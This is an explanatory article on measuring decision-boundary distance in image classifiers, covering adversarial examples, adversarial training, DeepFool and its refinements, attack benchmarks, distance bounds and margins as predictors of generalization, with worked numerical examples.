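# Measuring decision-boundary distance, curvature and thickness in trained neural networks

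## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial training

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Its decision boundary is the set of images at which the label switches. The boundary results from training on labelled examples, so researchers have to find where it lies afterwards. They describe it near a real image by its distance, its curvature, how abruptly the network's confidence drops across it, and how much closer it is in the nearest direction than in a random one. Interest in these measurements dates to 2013, when researchers discovered that a change too small for people to notice can move almost any photograph across the boundary.

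### Images as points in space

A digital image is a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale or three per pixel in colour. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a change to the image is a vector in that space. Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, so $d = 784$. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of ten classes of animals and vehicles at 32 × 32 pixels, so $d = 3{,}072$. ImageNet contains colour photographs, usually fed to networks at 224 × 224 pixels, so $d$ is about 150,000. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so every possible image lies in a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

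The size of a change $r$ depends on the norm used to measure it, so a distance means little unless its norm is stated. The Euclidean norm $\|r\|_2$ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The maximum norm $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. For example, shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (eight brightness steps out of 255) gives a maximum norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of 1.74, while shifting one number by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms.

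### Scores, probabilities and the surface F = 0

For each class $k$ the network computes a score $f_k(x)$, also called a logit, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, set out in their review:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_c e^{f_c}}$$

These numbers are called probabilities here only because they are positive and sum to one. A network with a top probability of 0.88 is not necessarily right 88% of the time. Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the normalizing sum and leaves $p_i/p_j = e^{f_i - f_j}$. The comparison between two classes therefore depends only on the logit difference $F = f_i - f_j$, where $i$ is the predicted class and $j$ is a rival.

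*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) both define the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of points where $F = 0$. This is one equation in $d$ unknowns, so it leaves a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10. With more than two classes, $F$ can also be zero where a third class outscores both $i$ and $j$, and the label doesn't change there. The real boundary is therefore the part of $F = 0$ where $i$ and $j$ tie for the highest score.

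The gradient $\nabla F$ is the vector of $F$'s $d$ partial derivatives. A tiny step $v$ along the boundary keeps $F$ at zero, so the first-order change $\nabla F \cdot v$ must be zero. This holds for every direction within the surface, so $\nabla F$ is normal to the boundary. Standard software computes this gradient with little more computation than running the network takes, so anyone who has found a point on the boundary can also find the boundary's orientation there.

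### An affine example

A classifier simple enough to solve by hand makes a useful reference case. Take two classes and inputs of 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, and let

$$F(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is a vector of 3,072 weights with Euclidean norm 20 and $b$ is a single number. Suppose that $F = 2$ at the input of interest. With two classes the softmax reduces to $1/(1 + e^{-F})$, so the predicted class has probability $1/(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.88$. On the boundary it has probability 0.5. The boundary itself is a flat hyperplane, and its normal is $w$ everywhere.

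The probability alone doesn't determine where the boundary lies, since doubling both $w$ and $b$ leaves the hyperplane in place but raises the probability at the input to 0.98. The values 20 and 2 were chosen for convenience rather than fitted to a real network, and no modern image network is affine over its whole input space. But every geometric quantity can be computed exactly for this classifier, whereas most of them have to be estimated for a trained network.

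### The finding that raised the question

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimization to search for the closest image that it misclassified. The resulting images looked identical to the originals. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the term similarly, as a natural-looking input that results from a small, carefully chosen perturbation of a real one and produces a wrong output. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) list logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines among the other methods vulnerable to adversarial examples.

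The finding was odd because the same networks did well on test images they had never seen. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also note that random noise has to be very strong before it changes a typical network's answer. So the boundary is far away in most directions and very near in a few. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the input space, so improbable that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit one. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite, that adversarial examples arise mainly because the networks are so linear.

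These explanations imply different boundary shapes. If the pockets are real, there should be a small region of error near each image, with the boundary curved tightly around it, and a step in a slightly different direction should miss that region. If the network is nearly linear, the boundary should be a broad, flat sheet close to the image, with everything on the far side misclassified and many directions leading there. Distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring more than the distance to the boundary.

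### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, so the loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training on MNIST in 2014. The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as one optimization inside another:

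$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, in their case every $\delta$ with maximum norm at most $\varepsilon$. The inner problem is to find the allowed change to each image that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimize that loss, averaged over the data.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent:

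1. Start from a random point in the allowed region around the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then train on the result in place of the original image.

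Each round computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big)$, where $\Pi_{x+S}$ projects the result back into the allowed set $x+S$. The update uses the sign of the gradient because the maximum norm limits each input value separately, so moving every value by the full step gives the largest first-order increase in the loss. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. For CIFAR-10, they took 7 steps of 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, on a brightness scale that runs to 255. Other work uses other sizes and norms. The adversarially trained networks that Paiton and colleagues examined had a training $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, which is not comparable with the 0.3 or the 8 without first converting norms and scales.

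Mądry and colleagues tested whether the inner search comes close to the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered with no outliers, which they take as evidence that it does. They concede that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist where gradient-based search doesn't reach it. The argument for the outer step is looser. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the worst perturbation, but it assumes an exact inner maximum and a smoother loss than these networks have. As empirical support, Mądry and colleagues report that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

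Adversarial training takes much more computation than standard training because every weight update needs an extra pass through the network and back for each inner step. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that it can take up to fifty times as much. It also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues tried it on very small ones, the trained networks predicted the same class for every input.

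The result is usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after any perturbation up to a set size. An attack can miss a perturbation that would cause a misclassification, so accuracy measured with an attack can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it. Stronger attacks gave lower figures for the same networks in tests by Mądry and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, 50.0% under the 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On their MNIST network, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered the figure from 93.2% to 89.3%.

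Mądry and colleagues illustrated their method with a drawing in which a straight line separates two sets of points, but separating the boxes of allowed perturbations around those points takes a much more crooked line. The drawing is a reasonable guess about how robustness should change a decision boundary, but it is only two-dimensional, and whether trained networks behave this way has to be tested.

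### Why nobody can just look

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that, for most networks in practical use, there is no closed-form description of the classification regions in current mathematics. Tabulating the regions by classifying every possible image is also infeasible, because allowing just ten brightness levels for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image already gives $10^{3072}$ images. Paiton and colleagues say that even finding the nearest boundary point exactly is infeasible in their own search.

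Researchers therefore measure the boundary locally. They pick a test image, search outward until the label changes, and evaluate $F$ and its derivatives at the point they reach. They repeat this for more images and average the results. Fawzi and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and Paiton and colleagues used 100 (50 for their curvature measurements). The results describe the boundary only near those images, at the points the search found.

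Pictures are of limited help. Some researchers project the whole space onto a plane, but Paiton and colleagues point out that distant points can then land on the same spot, distances are distorted, and a point on the plane can't be mapped back to an image. A slice avoids these problems. It is the plane $x + \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each point is coloured by the label the network gives it. Distances within the slice are true distances. The difficulty is choosing a slice, because even varying only two of the 3,072 numbers at a time gives about 4.7 million planes through each image.

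The affine example shows how much the choice of directions matters, because accurate plots of the same hyperplane can look very different. If both directions are perpendicular to $w$, then $F = 2$ over the entire plane, and the plot is one solid colour however far it extends. If one of the directions is $w$, the boundary appears as a straight line at its true distance. For planes in between, the line appears at that distance or farther away.

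The decision boundaries of trained networks can also bend. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduce four slices through the same image for one network. The boundary is strongly curved in two of them, flat in a third, and very far from the image in the fourth, which runs along two random directions. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows the same contrast. Wrong labels are far from the image in a random plane, but when one axis is an adversarial direction, they are so near that the altered images look unchanged. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) prints several slices through a single CIFAR-10 test image because each shows something different. Fawzi and colleagues drew a slice through two ImageNet photographs with the same label in which the straight line between them crosses four other classes' regions, although they found that such lines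 usually stay inside the region of the shared label.

A slice shows the decision boundary in only one plane, so readers need to know how that plane was chosen. Paiton and colleagues explain that one axis of their plane is an adversarial direction and that the plane also contains the farthest boundary point they sampled in the surrounding subspace.

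## Distance to the boundary and how it is estimated

The distance from an image to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest change that gives the image a different label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x),$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label that the network predicts for $x$. The vector $r$ that attains the minimum is the minimal perturbation. Work on generalization usually calls its length the input margin. The definition refers to the predicted label rather than the correct one, so even a misclassified image has a positive distance. Robustness benchmarks count that distance as zero instead, since the network is already wrong, and averages from the two conventions don't match.

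### The affine case

For the affine classifier $F(x) = w \cdot x + b$ the distance has an exact formula. Changing $x$ by $r$ changes $F$ by $w \cdot r$, so reaching the boundary takes $w \cdot r = -F(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $|w \cdot r|$ is at most $\|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$, and no perturbation shorter than $|F(x)|/\|w\|_2$ can get there. The perturbation of exactly that length runs along $w$:

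$$r^* = -\frac{F(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r^*\|_2 = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

In the running example, $F = 2$ and $\|w\|_2 = 20$, so the distance is 0.1. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles both $F$ and $\|w\|_2$, so the distance stays at 0.1. This distance is tiny for a CIFAR-10 image, because a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers alters each by 0.0018, less than half of one brightness step.

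The denominator is different for other norms. For the maximum norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. If all 3,072 weights in the example have the same magnitude, that sum is about 1,109 and the distance is 2/1,109, or 0.0018 again.

With more than two classes there is one hyperplane for each rival $j$, and the distance is the smallest of the separate distances:

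$$\Delta(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2}.$$

The class with the nearest boundary need not be the one with the second-highest score. If the example had a third class that trailed the predicted class by 3, compared with 2 for the runner-up, but whose weight difference had norm 50, its boundary would be at distance 3/50 = 0.06, nearer than the runner-up's.

### DeepFool

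A trained network isn't affine, but near any given point its scores are approximately so. DeepFool applies the affine formula over and over:

1. At the current point, compute each rival's logit difference $F_j$ and its gradient.
2. Treat every $F_j$ as affine, with the gradient in place of $w$, and estimate the distance to each rival's boundary as $|F_j|/\|\nabla F_j\|_2$.
3. Step onto the nearest of these linearized boundaries.
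4. If the label hasn't changed, go back to the first step from the new point.
5. Add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

A two-dimensional example shows why the last multiplication is needed. Suppose the sign of $F = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$ gives the label, so the boundary is the circle of radius 1, and the starting point is (1.5, 0). The first step moves the point to 1.083 on the horizontal axis, the second to 1.003 and the third to 1.000005. The steps converge on the circle without crossing it. Lengthening the total perturbation by 2% moves the point across the circle and gives a perturbation of length 0.51, compared with a true distance of 0.5.

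With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for a single equation in many unknowns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the minimal perturbation, but they believe from experience that it comes close.

The DeepFool paper's measurements are now mainly of historical interest. The paper divided the length of each perturbation that changed the classification by the length of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test set. The average was 0.20 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST; 0.023 for a larger network on CIFAR-10; and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. DeepFool found these perturbations in fewer than three iterations. The optimization method of Szegedy and colleagues gave slightly longer perturbations (0.024 on the same CIFAR-10 network) and took over 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

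Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were about five times as long as DeepFool's. This somewhat overstates the gap, because they used one $\varepsilon$ for the whole data set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images. In another test, they trained a CIFAR-10 network further on fast-gradient examples and tracked its distance to the boundary with both methods. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the gain from the extra training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass through the data.

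### Steps that go too far or the wrong way

If DeepFool starts inside the circle, at (0.5, 0), then $F = -0.75$ and the gradient has norm 1, so the first step has length 0.75 and ends at (1.25, 0). The label changes there, so DeepFool stops with an estimate 50% larger than the true distance of 0.5. The gradient norm grows toward the boundary, so the linearization at the starting point puts the boundary too far away.

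A search back along the segment fixes this case. It repeatedly halves the interval between the last point with the old label and the first with the new one, and the end point converges to (1, 0). Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, instead modified DeepFool so that the step keeps its sign and a point that has crossed the boundary steps back towards it. He also scaled the steps down. On ten CIFAR-10 networks, smaller steps gave closer boundary points but required more iterations. With steps at three quarters of full length or less, the mean distances were shorter than those from a much slower constrained optimizer.

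*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tests whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the boundary, as minimal perturbations must. If they do, shortening them even slightly should restore the original label. The paper shortens the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. The share that still fooled the network collapsed only after about a tenth of the length had been cut, which is more than a 2% overshoot would explain.

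A minimal perturbation must also meet the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise sliding its end point along the boundary would shorten it. The gradient $\nabla F$ is normal to the boundary, so the cosine of the angle between $r$ and $\nabla F$ should be 1. DeepFool's perturbations had an average cosine of 0.89 on LeNet, but 0.14 on the ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WideResNet-28-10, a wider 28-layer network. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of 82 degrees, so the perturbation ran almost parallel to the boundary.

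SuperDeepFool adds a projection. Once DeepFool has produced a misclassified point $x + r$, take the unit normal $n = \nabla F/\|\nabla F\|_2$ there and replace $r$ by

$$r' = (r \cdot n)\, n.$$

The new vector $r'$ points along the normal, and its length is the length of $r$ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. If the boundary were flat and $x + r$ lay on it, $x + r'$ would be the boundary point nearest to $x$. If the boundary is curved, $x + r'$ may not reach it and may keep the original label. DeepFool then starts again from $x + r'$ and repeats until the projected point is misclassified.

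The cosine rose to 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the WideResNet, which correspond to angles of 44 and 37 degrees, so this is only a partial remedy. The distances still shrank considerably. On the WideResNet the median fell from 0.26 to 0.09, with 25 gradient computations per image instead of 14. Projecting more often didn't help. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, the median was 0.13 with one projection after each DeepFool step and 0.14 with three. It was 0.10 when DeepFool ran until the label changed before each projection.

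A perturbation can also end on the boundary and be perpendicular to it there without being minimal. For example, if the circle is flattened into the ellipse $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 = 1$ and the starting point is still (0.5, 0), DeepFool steps along the horizontal axis and a search back ends at (1, 0). The perturbation has both properties, and projecting doesn't change it. Its length is 0.5, but the nearest boundary points are (0.67, ±0.37), at a distance of 0.41.

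### Other attacks and how they compare

DeepFool belongs to a family of minimum-norm attacks, methods that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The best known is the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the notation of *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), it minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathcal{L}(x + \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, usually based on the logit difference, that is large while the label is still correct. If $c$ is too small, the optimizer shrinks $\delta$ and the label never changes. If $c$ is too large, the label changes but $\delta$ is longer than necessary. The attack therefore has to repeat the whole optimization for several values of $c$, which makes it expensive.

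Later attacks avoid that search. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) takes the perturbation's direction from the gradient and sets its length separately. It projects the perturbation onto a ball, whose radius it shrinks when the attack succeeds and enlarges when it fails. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends DDN to other norms. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) linearizes the boundary as DeepFool does, but its projections also keep the point close to the original image. ALMA (augmented Lagrangian) treats misclassification as a constraint and adjusts the penalty for violating it during the optimization.

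Attacks with a fixed limit on perturbation size, such as projected gradient descent, can also measure distance if one runs them at various limits and searches for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size automatically.

Comparisons by the inventors of these attacks are hard to trust, because each group picks its own networks, settings and limit on computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, with forward and backward passes counted separately. For every image they recorded the shortest perturbation that any attack had found. They plotted the share of images still correctly classified against perturbation size for each attack, and scored the attack by how close its curve came to that of the pooled best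 results. An attack scores 100 if it matched the best known distance on every image, and near 0 if it hardly ever succeeded within the largest perturbation size the pooled attacks needed. The table gives the Euclidean scores of the best implementation of each attack on three of their CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Gradient-obfuscating | Passes per image (undefended) |
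|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | 98.9 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 1,115 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 98.4 | 37.6 | 1,998 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 | 2,000 |
| FMN | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 | 2,000 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 1,981 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 95.5 | 79.0 | 1,998 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 161 |

On the undefended and adversarially trained networks, every attack except DeepFool comes within five points of the best known distances, so the choice among these attacks matters little there. DeepFool takes much less computation but is much less accurate. The choice of software matters more than the choice among the other attacks. On the undefended network, FMN scored 97.6 in its original code and 66.2 in Foolbox, a popular library, and the Carlini–Wagner implementations ranged from 65.3 to 96.0.

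The benchmark isn't fully independent, because its creators include Rony and Ben Ayed, who helped invent DDN and ALMA, and Pintor, Biggio and Roli, who helped invent FMN. But APGD comes from a different group and does at least as well, which suggests that the scoring doesn't strongly favor the creators' own methods.

SuperDeepFool wasn't among the attacks tested, so the evidence for it comes from the paper that introduced it. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, that paper reports a median distance of 0.09 with 37 gradient computations, against 0.10 for FAB with 900, 0.10 for FMN with 1,000 and 0.21 for Carlini–Wagner with more than 80,000. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, ALMA found smaller distances than SuperDeepFool, with a median of 1.26 against 1.37, but it used 1,000 gradients to SuperDeepFool's 52. Carlini–Wagner changed the label of fewer than 5% of images on that network. The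 large differences in gradient counts are partly due to settings, since Carlini–Wagner did nearly as well as DDN in AttackBench under the same limit of 2,000 passes.

### Upper and lower bounds

If an attack finds a misclassified point at distance 0.3, the true distance to the boundary is at most 0.3. It could be far less, and no number of failed searches at smaller distances would rule that out. Every distance from a successful attack is therefore an upper bound, including the best distance across attacks in AttackBench.

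Attacks overestimate the distance by different factors on different networks, so the error doesn't cancel out when networks are compared. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report median distances of 0.31 with DeepFool and 0.09 with SuperDeepFool when the network is trained normally, and 1.36 and 0.80 when it is trained adversarially. Adversarial training therefore multiplies the distance by about 4 as measured by DeepFool and by about 9 as measured by SuperDeepFool. DeepFool, the weaker attack, overestimates both distances, but it overestimates the smaller one by a larger factor, which makes its ratio about half as large.

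Running several attacks on each image and keeping the shortest perturbation tightens the bound. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses such ensembles to evaluate robustness at three computing budgets, the largest three times the smallest. In six of eight combinations of norm and dataset, the networks ranked in the same order at all three budgets. This suggests that the ranking is not very sensitive to the amount of computation in this range, but the attacks all follow gradients and could all miss the same nearby point.

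A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the label. The simplest proof bounds the steepness of $F$. If $\|\nabla F\|_2$ is at most $K$ everywhere within distance $\rho$ of the image, a perturbation of length $\rho$ changes $F$ by at most $K\rho$, so the label can't change while $K\rho < |F|$. For the circle and the start at (0.5, 0), the gradient's norm within distance $\rho$ is at most $1 + 2\rho$. Solving $\rho(1 + 2\rho) = 0.75$ gives $\rho = 0.41$. The true distance therefore lies between 0.41 and DeepFool's 0.75, and searching back toward the start lowers the upper bound to 0.5.

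For a deep network, bounds on the steepness are usually very loose, so the guaranteed distance can be a small fraction of the real one. A solver can compute the exact distance when the network consists of piecewise-linear units, each of which is either on or off. Within one pattern of on and off units, the network is affine, and the solver can find the nearest boundary point there by convex optimization. But the number of patterns can double with every unit, so exact distances are available only for small networks. For the image networks in the table above, researchers have upper bounds on the distance and, at best, a much smaller guaranteed lower bound.

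### Vanishing gradients

All of these attacks depend on gradients, and the formula $|F|/\|\nabla F\|_2$ gives a very large value when the gradient is small. From (0.1, 0) inside the circle, the first step has length 4.95, although the boundary is only 0.9 away. At the centre the gradient is zero, so there is no direction to follow.

The choice of function to differentiate can also make gradients small. If the input in the affine example is moved farther out, so that $F = 20$ and the distance is 1, the gradient of $F$ is still $w$, but the gradient of the predicted class's probability is $p(1-p)\,w$, or about two billionths of $w$. An attack with steps proportional to the probability gradient would hardly leave its starting point. DeepFool avoids this by working with scores. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of their top-ranked attacks normalize the gradient or project it so that the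 step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

Some defences make gradients useless, on purpose or by accident. Wiyatno and colleagues call this gradient masking, and they include both vanishing gradients and gradients disrupted by random or non-differentiable operations. On the gradient-obfuscating network in AttackBench, one implementation of DeepFool changed the label of every image but scored only 0.9, because its perturbations were far longer than necessary. APGD found boundary points much closer to the same images. A researcher who looked only at DeepFool's success rate would see nothing wrong and would conclude that the boundary was very far away.

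### Points outside the pixel range

The definition of $\Delta(x)$ allows any $r$, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a perturbation can't make a black pixel darker. Requiring $x + r$ to be a valid image can only increase the distance. In the affine example, suppose that pixels already at 0 or 1 account for half of $\|w\|_2^2$, and that the minimal perturbation would push all of them out of range. Those pixels must stay fixed. The remaining weights have norm $20/\sqrt{2} = 14.1$, so the distance rises from 0.1 to 0.14, provided that no other pixel reaches its limit. This effect is especially likely with MNIST images because most of their pixels are pure black.

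AttackBench imposes the valid pixel range on every attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues clip SuperDeepFool's images to this range when they compare it with other attacks, and Mouton clips after every step. He notes that the original description of DeepFool doesn't mention clipping, so older DeepFool distances may have been measured to points that aren't valid images.

### How good is a single step?

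Many studies skip the iterations and use the length of the first step, $|F|/\|\nabla F\|_2$, as the distance. This takes one gradient per rival class but does not check whether the predicted point lies on the boundary.

For the circle, the estimate from a starting point $(a, 0)$ is $|a^2 - 1|/(2a)$ and the true distance is $|a - 1|$, so the estimate is off by a factor of exactly $(1 + a)/(2a)$. It is 2.6% too long at $a = 0.95$, 50% too long at $a = 0.5$, and 5.5 times the true distance at $a = 0.1$. Outside the circle, at $a = 1.5$, it is 17% too short. The estimate is good near the boundary and worsens with distance. It is too long when $F$ gets steeper on the way to the boundary and too short when $F$ gets flatter.

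Mouton tested the one-step estimate on two families of small image classifiers, with ten networks from each and 500 training images per network. He computed the reference distances by running the modified DeepFool for 100 iterations with steps at a quarter of full length, after which the top two scores differed by at most 0.0001. These distances are still upper bounds, but they are measured to actual points next to the boundary.

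The one-step estimate agreed well with the reference for images close to the boundary. It became less accurate as the distance grew, and was sometimes too long and sometimes too short. Mouton contrasts this with earlier work by Yousefzadeh and O'Leary on fully connected networks, where the estimate was also accurate at small distances but consistently and severely too short at larger ones. In Mouton's tests, the average estimate was too long for all ten networks in the CIFAR-10 family and close to correct for the ten in the other family. Comparing the two families with one-step estimates would therefore overstate the distances for the CIFAR-10 networks.

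## How distances are distributed, and what they say about generalization

The distance to the boundary describes one image. To describe a network, researchers measure the distance for many images and look at the whole distribution, which also determines the network's robust accuracy. A network classifies an image correctly under every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$ exactly when it gets the original image right and the boundary is more than $\varepsilon$ away. Robust accuracy at size $\varepsilon$ is therefore the share of test images that meet both conditions:

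$$A(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[\hat{k}(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ \Delta(x) > \varepsilon\big].$$

Ten invented distances show how this works.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Distance | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With no perturbation the accuracy is 80%. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ images A and B no longer count as correct, which leaves 60%. At 0.2 only F, G and H still count (30%), and at 0.3 only G and H (20%). The curve falls by ten points at the distance of each correctly classified image, so the full curve gives those eight distances. It doesn't give the distances of I and J, because they are misclassified from the start and count as failures at every $\varepsilon$.

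The area under the curve is 0.18, which is the mean distance when misclassified images count as zero. The mean is 0.19 if the misclassified images, I and J, keep their own distances, and 0.225 if they are left out. Published averages use all three conventions.

When two networks have the same mean distance, which one is more robust can depend on $\varepsilon$. Suppose a second network also gets eight of the ten images right, but with all eight at distance 0.225. Its area is also 0.18. Its robust accuracy is 80% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, compared with 30% for the first network, but 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, compared with 20% for the first.

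### What "margin" refers to

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, point out that "margin" can mean a distance at the input, a distance inside the network, or a difference in score.

The score margin is the logit difference $F$. Rescaling the weights changes $F$ without moving the boundary, so score margins are hard to compare between networks unless one divides them by some measure of how steeply the scores change.

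The activations of layer $l$ form a vector $x^l$, which the remaining layers classify. A hidden margin is the distance from $x^l$ to the decision boundary of that classifier. The one-step estimate still applies, with the gradient taken with respect to $x^l$ instead of the pixels. Hidden margins have their own scaling problem. In a network of rectified linear units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. However, it makes the hidden margins at the first of those layers ten times as large.

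Researchers also summarize margins in different ways. A support vector machine, the classical linear method, picks the hyperplane that maximizes the smallest distance to any training point. In the table, the smallest margin among correctly classified images is 0.05, and image A alone determines it. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues use the whole distribution because they consider the smallest margin too sensitive to outliers.

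### Distances during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found that the boundary moved closer to the training images after the first pass through the data, although one might expect training to push it away. They trained small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale clothing images in the same format, and used DeepFool to track the average distance to the boundary over 1,000 images.

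Before training, the images lie very close to the boundary. The average distance jumps after one epoch (a full pass through the training data), then falls, quickly at first and more slowly later. Test images are about as far from the boundary as training images throughout. On MNIST the decline is small but visible, even though the test error is already close to zero.

Mickisch and colleagues reject two explanations for the shrinking distances. The first is overfitting, which should make the test error rise, but the distances shrink while the test error is still falling. The second is that the networks are too small to be accurate while keeping their decision boundaries far from the data. But when the same architectures are trained adversarially, with half of each training batch replaced by adversarial examples, the average distance stays high, with a slight decline on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST,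 the Euclidean distance is nearly twice that of the normally trained network, even though the training perturbations were limited in the maximum norm, not the Euclidean norm. This argument requires the two networks to be about equally accurate, which is true on MNIST, where both reach near-perfect test accuracy.

Misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they get closer as training proceeds, with or without adversarial examples. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss penalizes these mistakes, so training moves the boundary towards them. Once the boundary passes such an image, the image is correctly classified but still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. This can't fully explain the decline in that average, because the distances of correctly classified images also shrink more generally.

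The paper reports the same decline for CIFAR-10 but defers those results to a later version, so the published evidence comes from two easy greyscale datasets. That evidence also depends on DeepFool, whose error differs from network to network and may well change during training. Mickisch and colleagues call for a check with stronger attacks. If the error follows the same pattern as in the ResNet-50 comparison between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool, it probably makes the gap for the adversarially trained networks look smaller than it is.

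### Do larger margins mean better generalization?

Intuitively, larger distances should help generalization, because new images differ from the training images, and a training image far from the boundary leaves more room for such differences before the label changes. Statistical learning theory makes this argument precise for support vector machines. The argument applies to networks that fit their training data equally well. The results for deep networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy rises as distances fall, therefore don't contradict it, because a network after one epoch hasn't yet fitted its training data.

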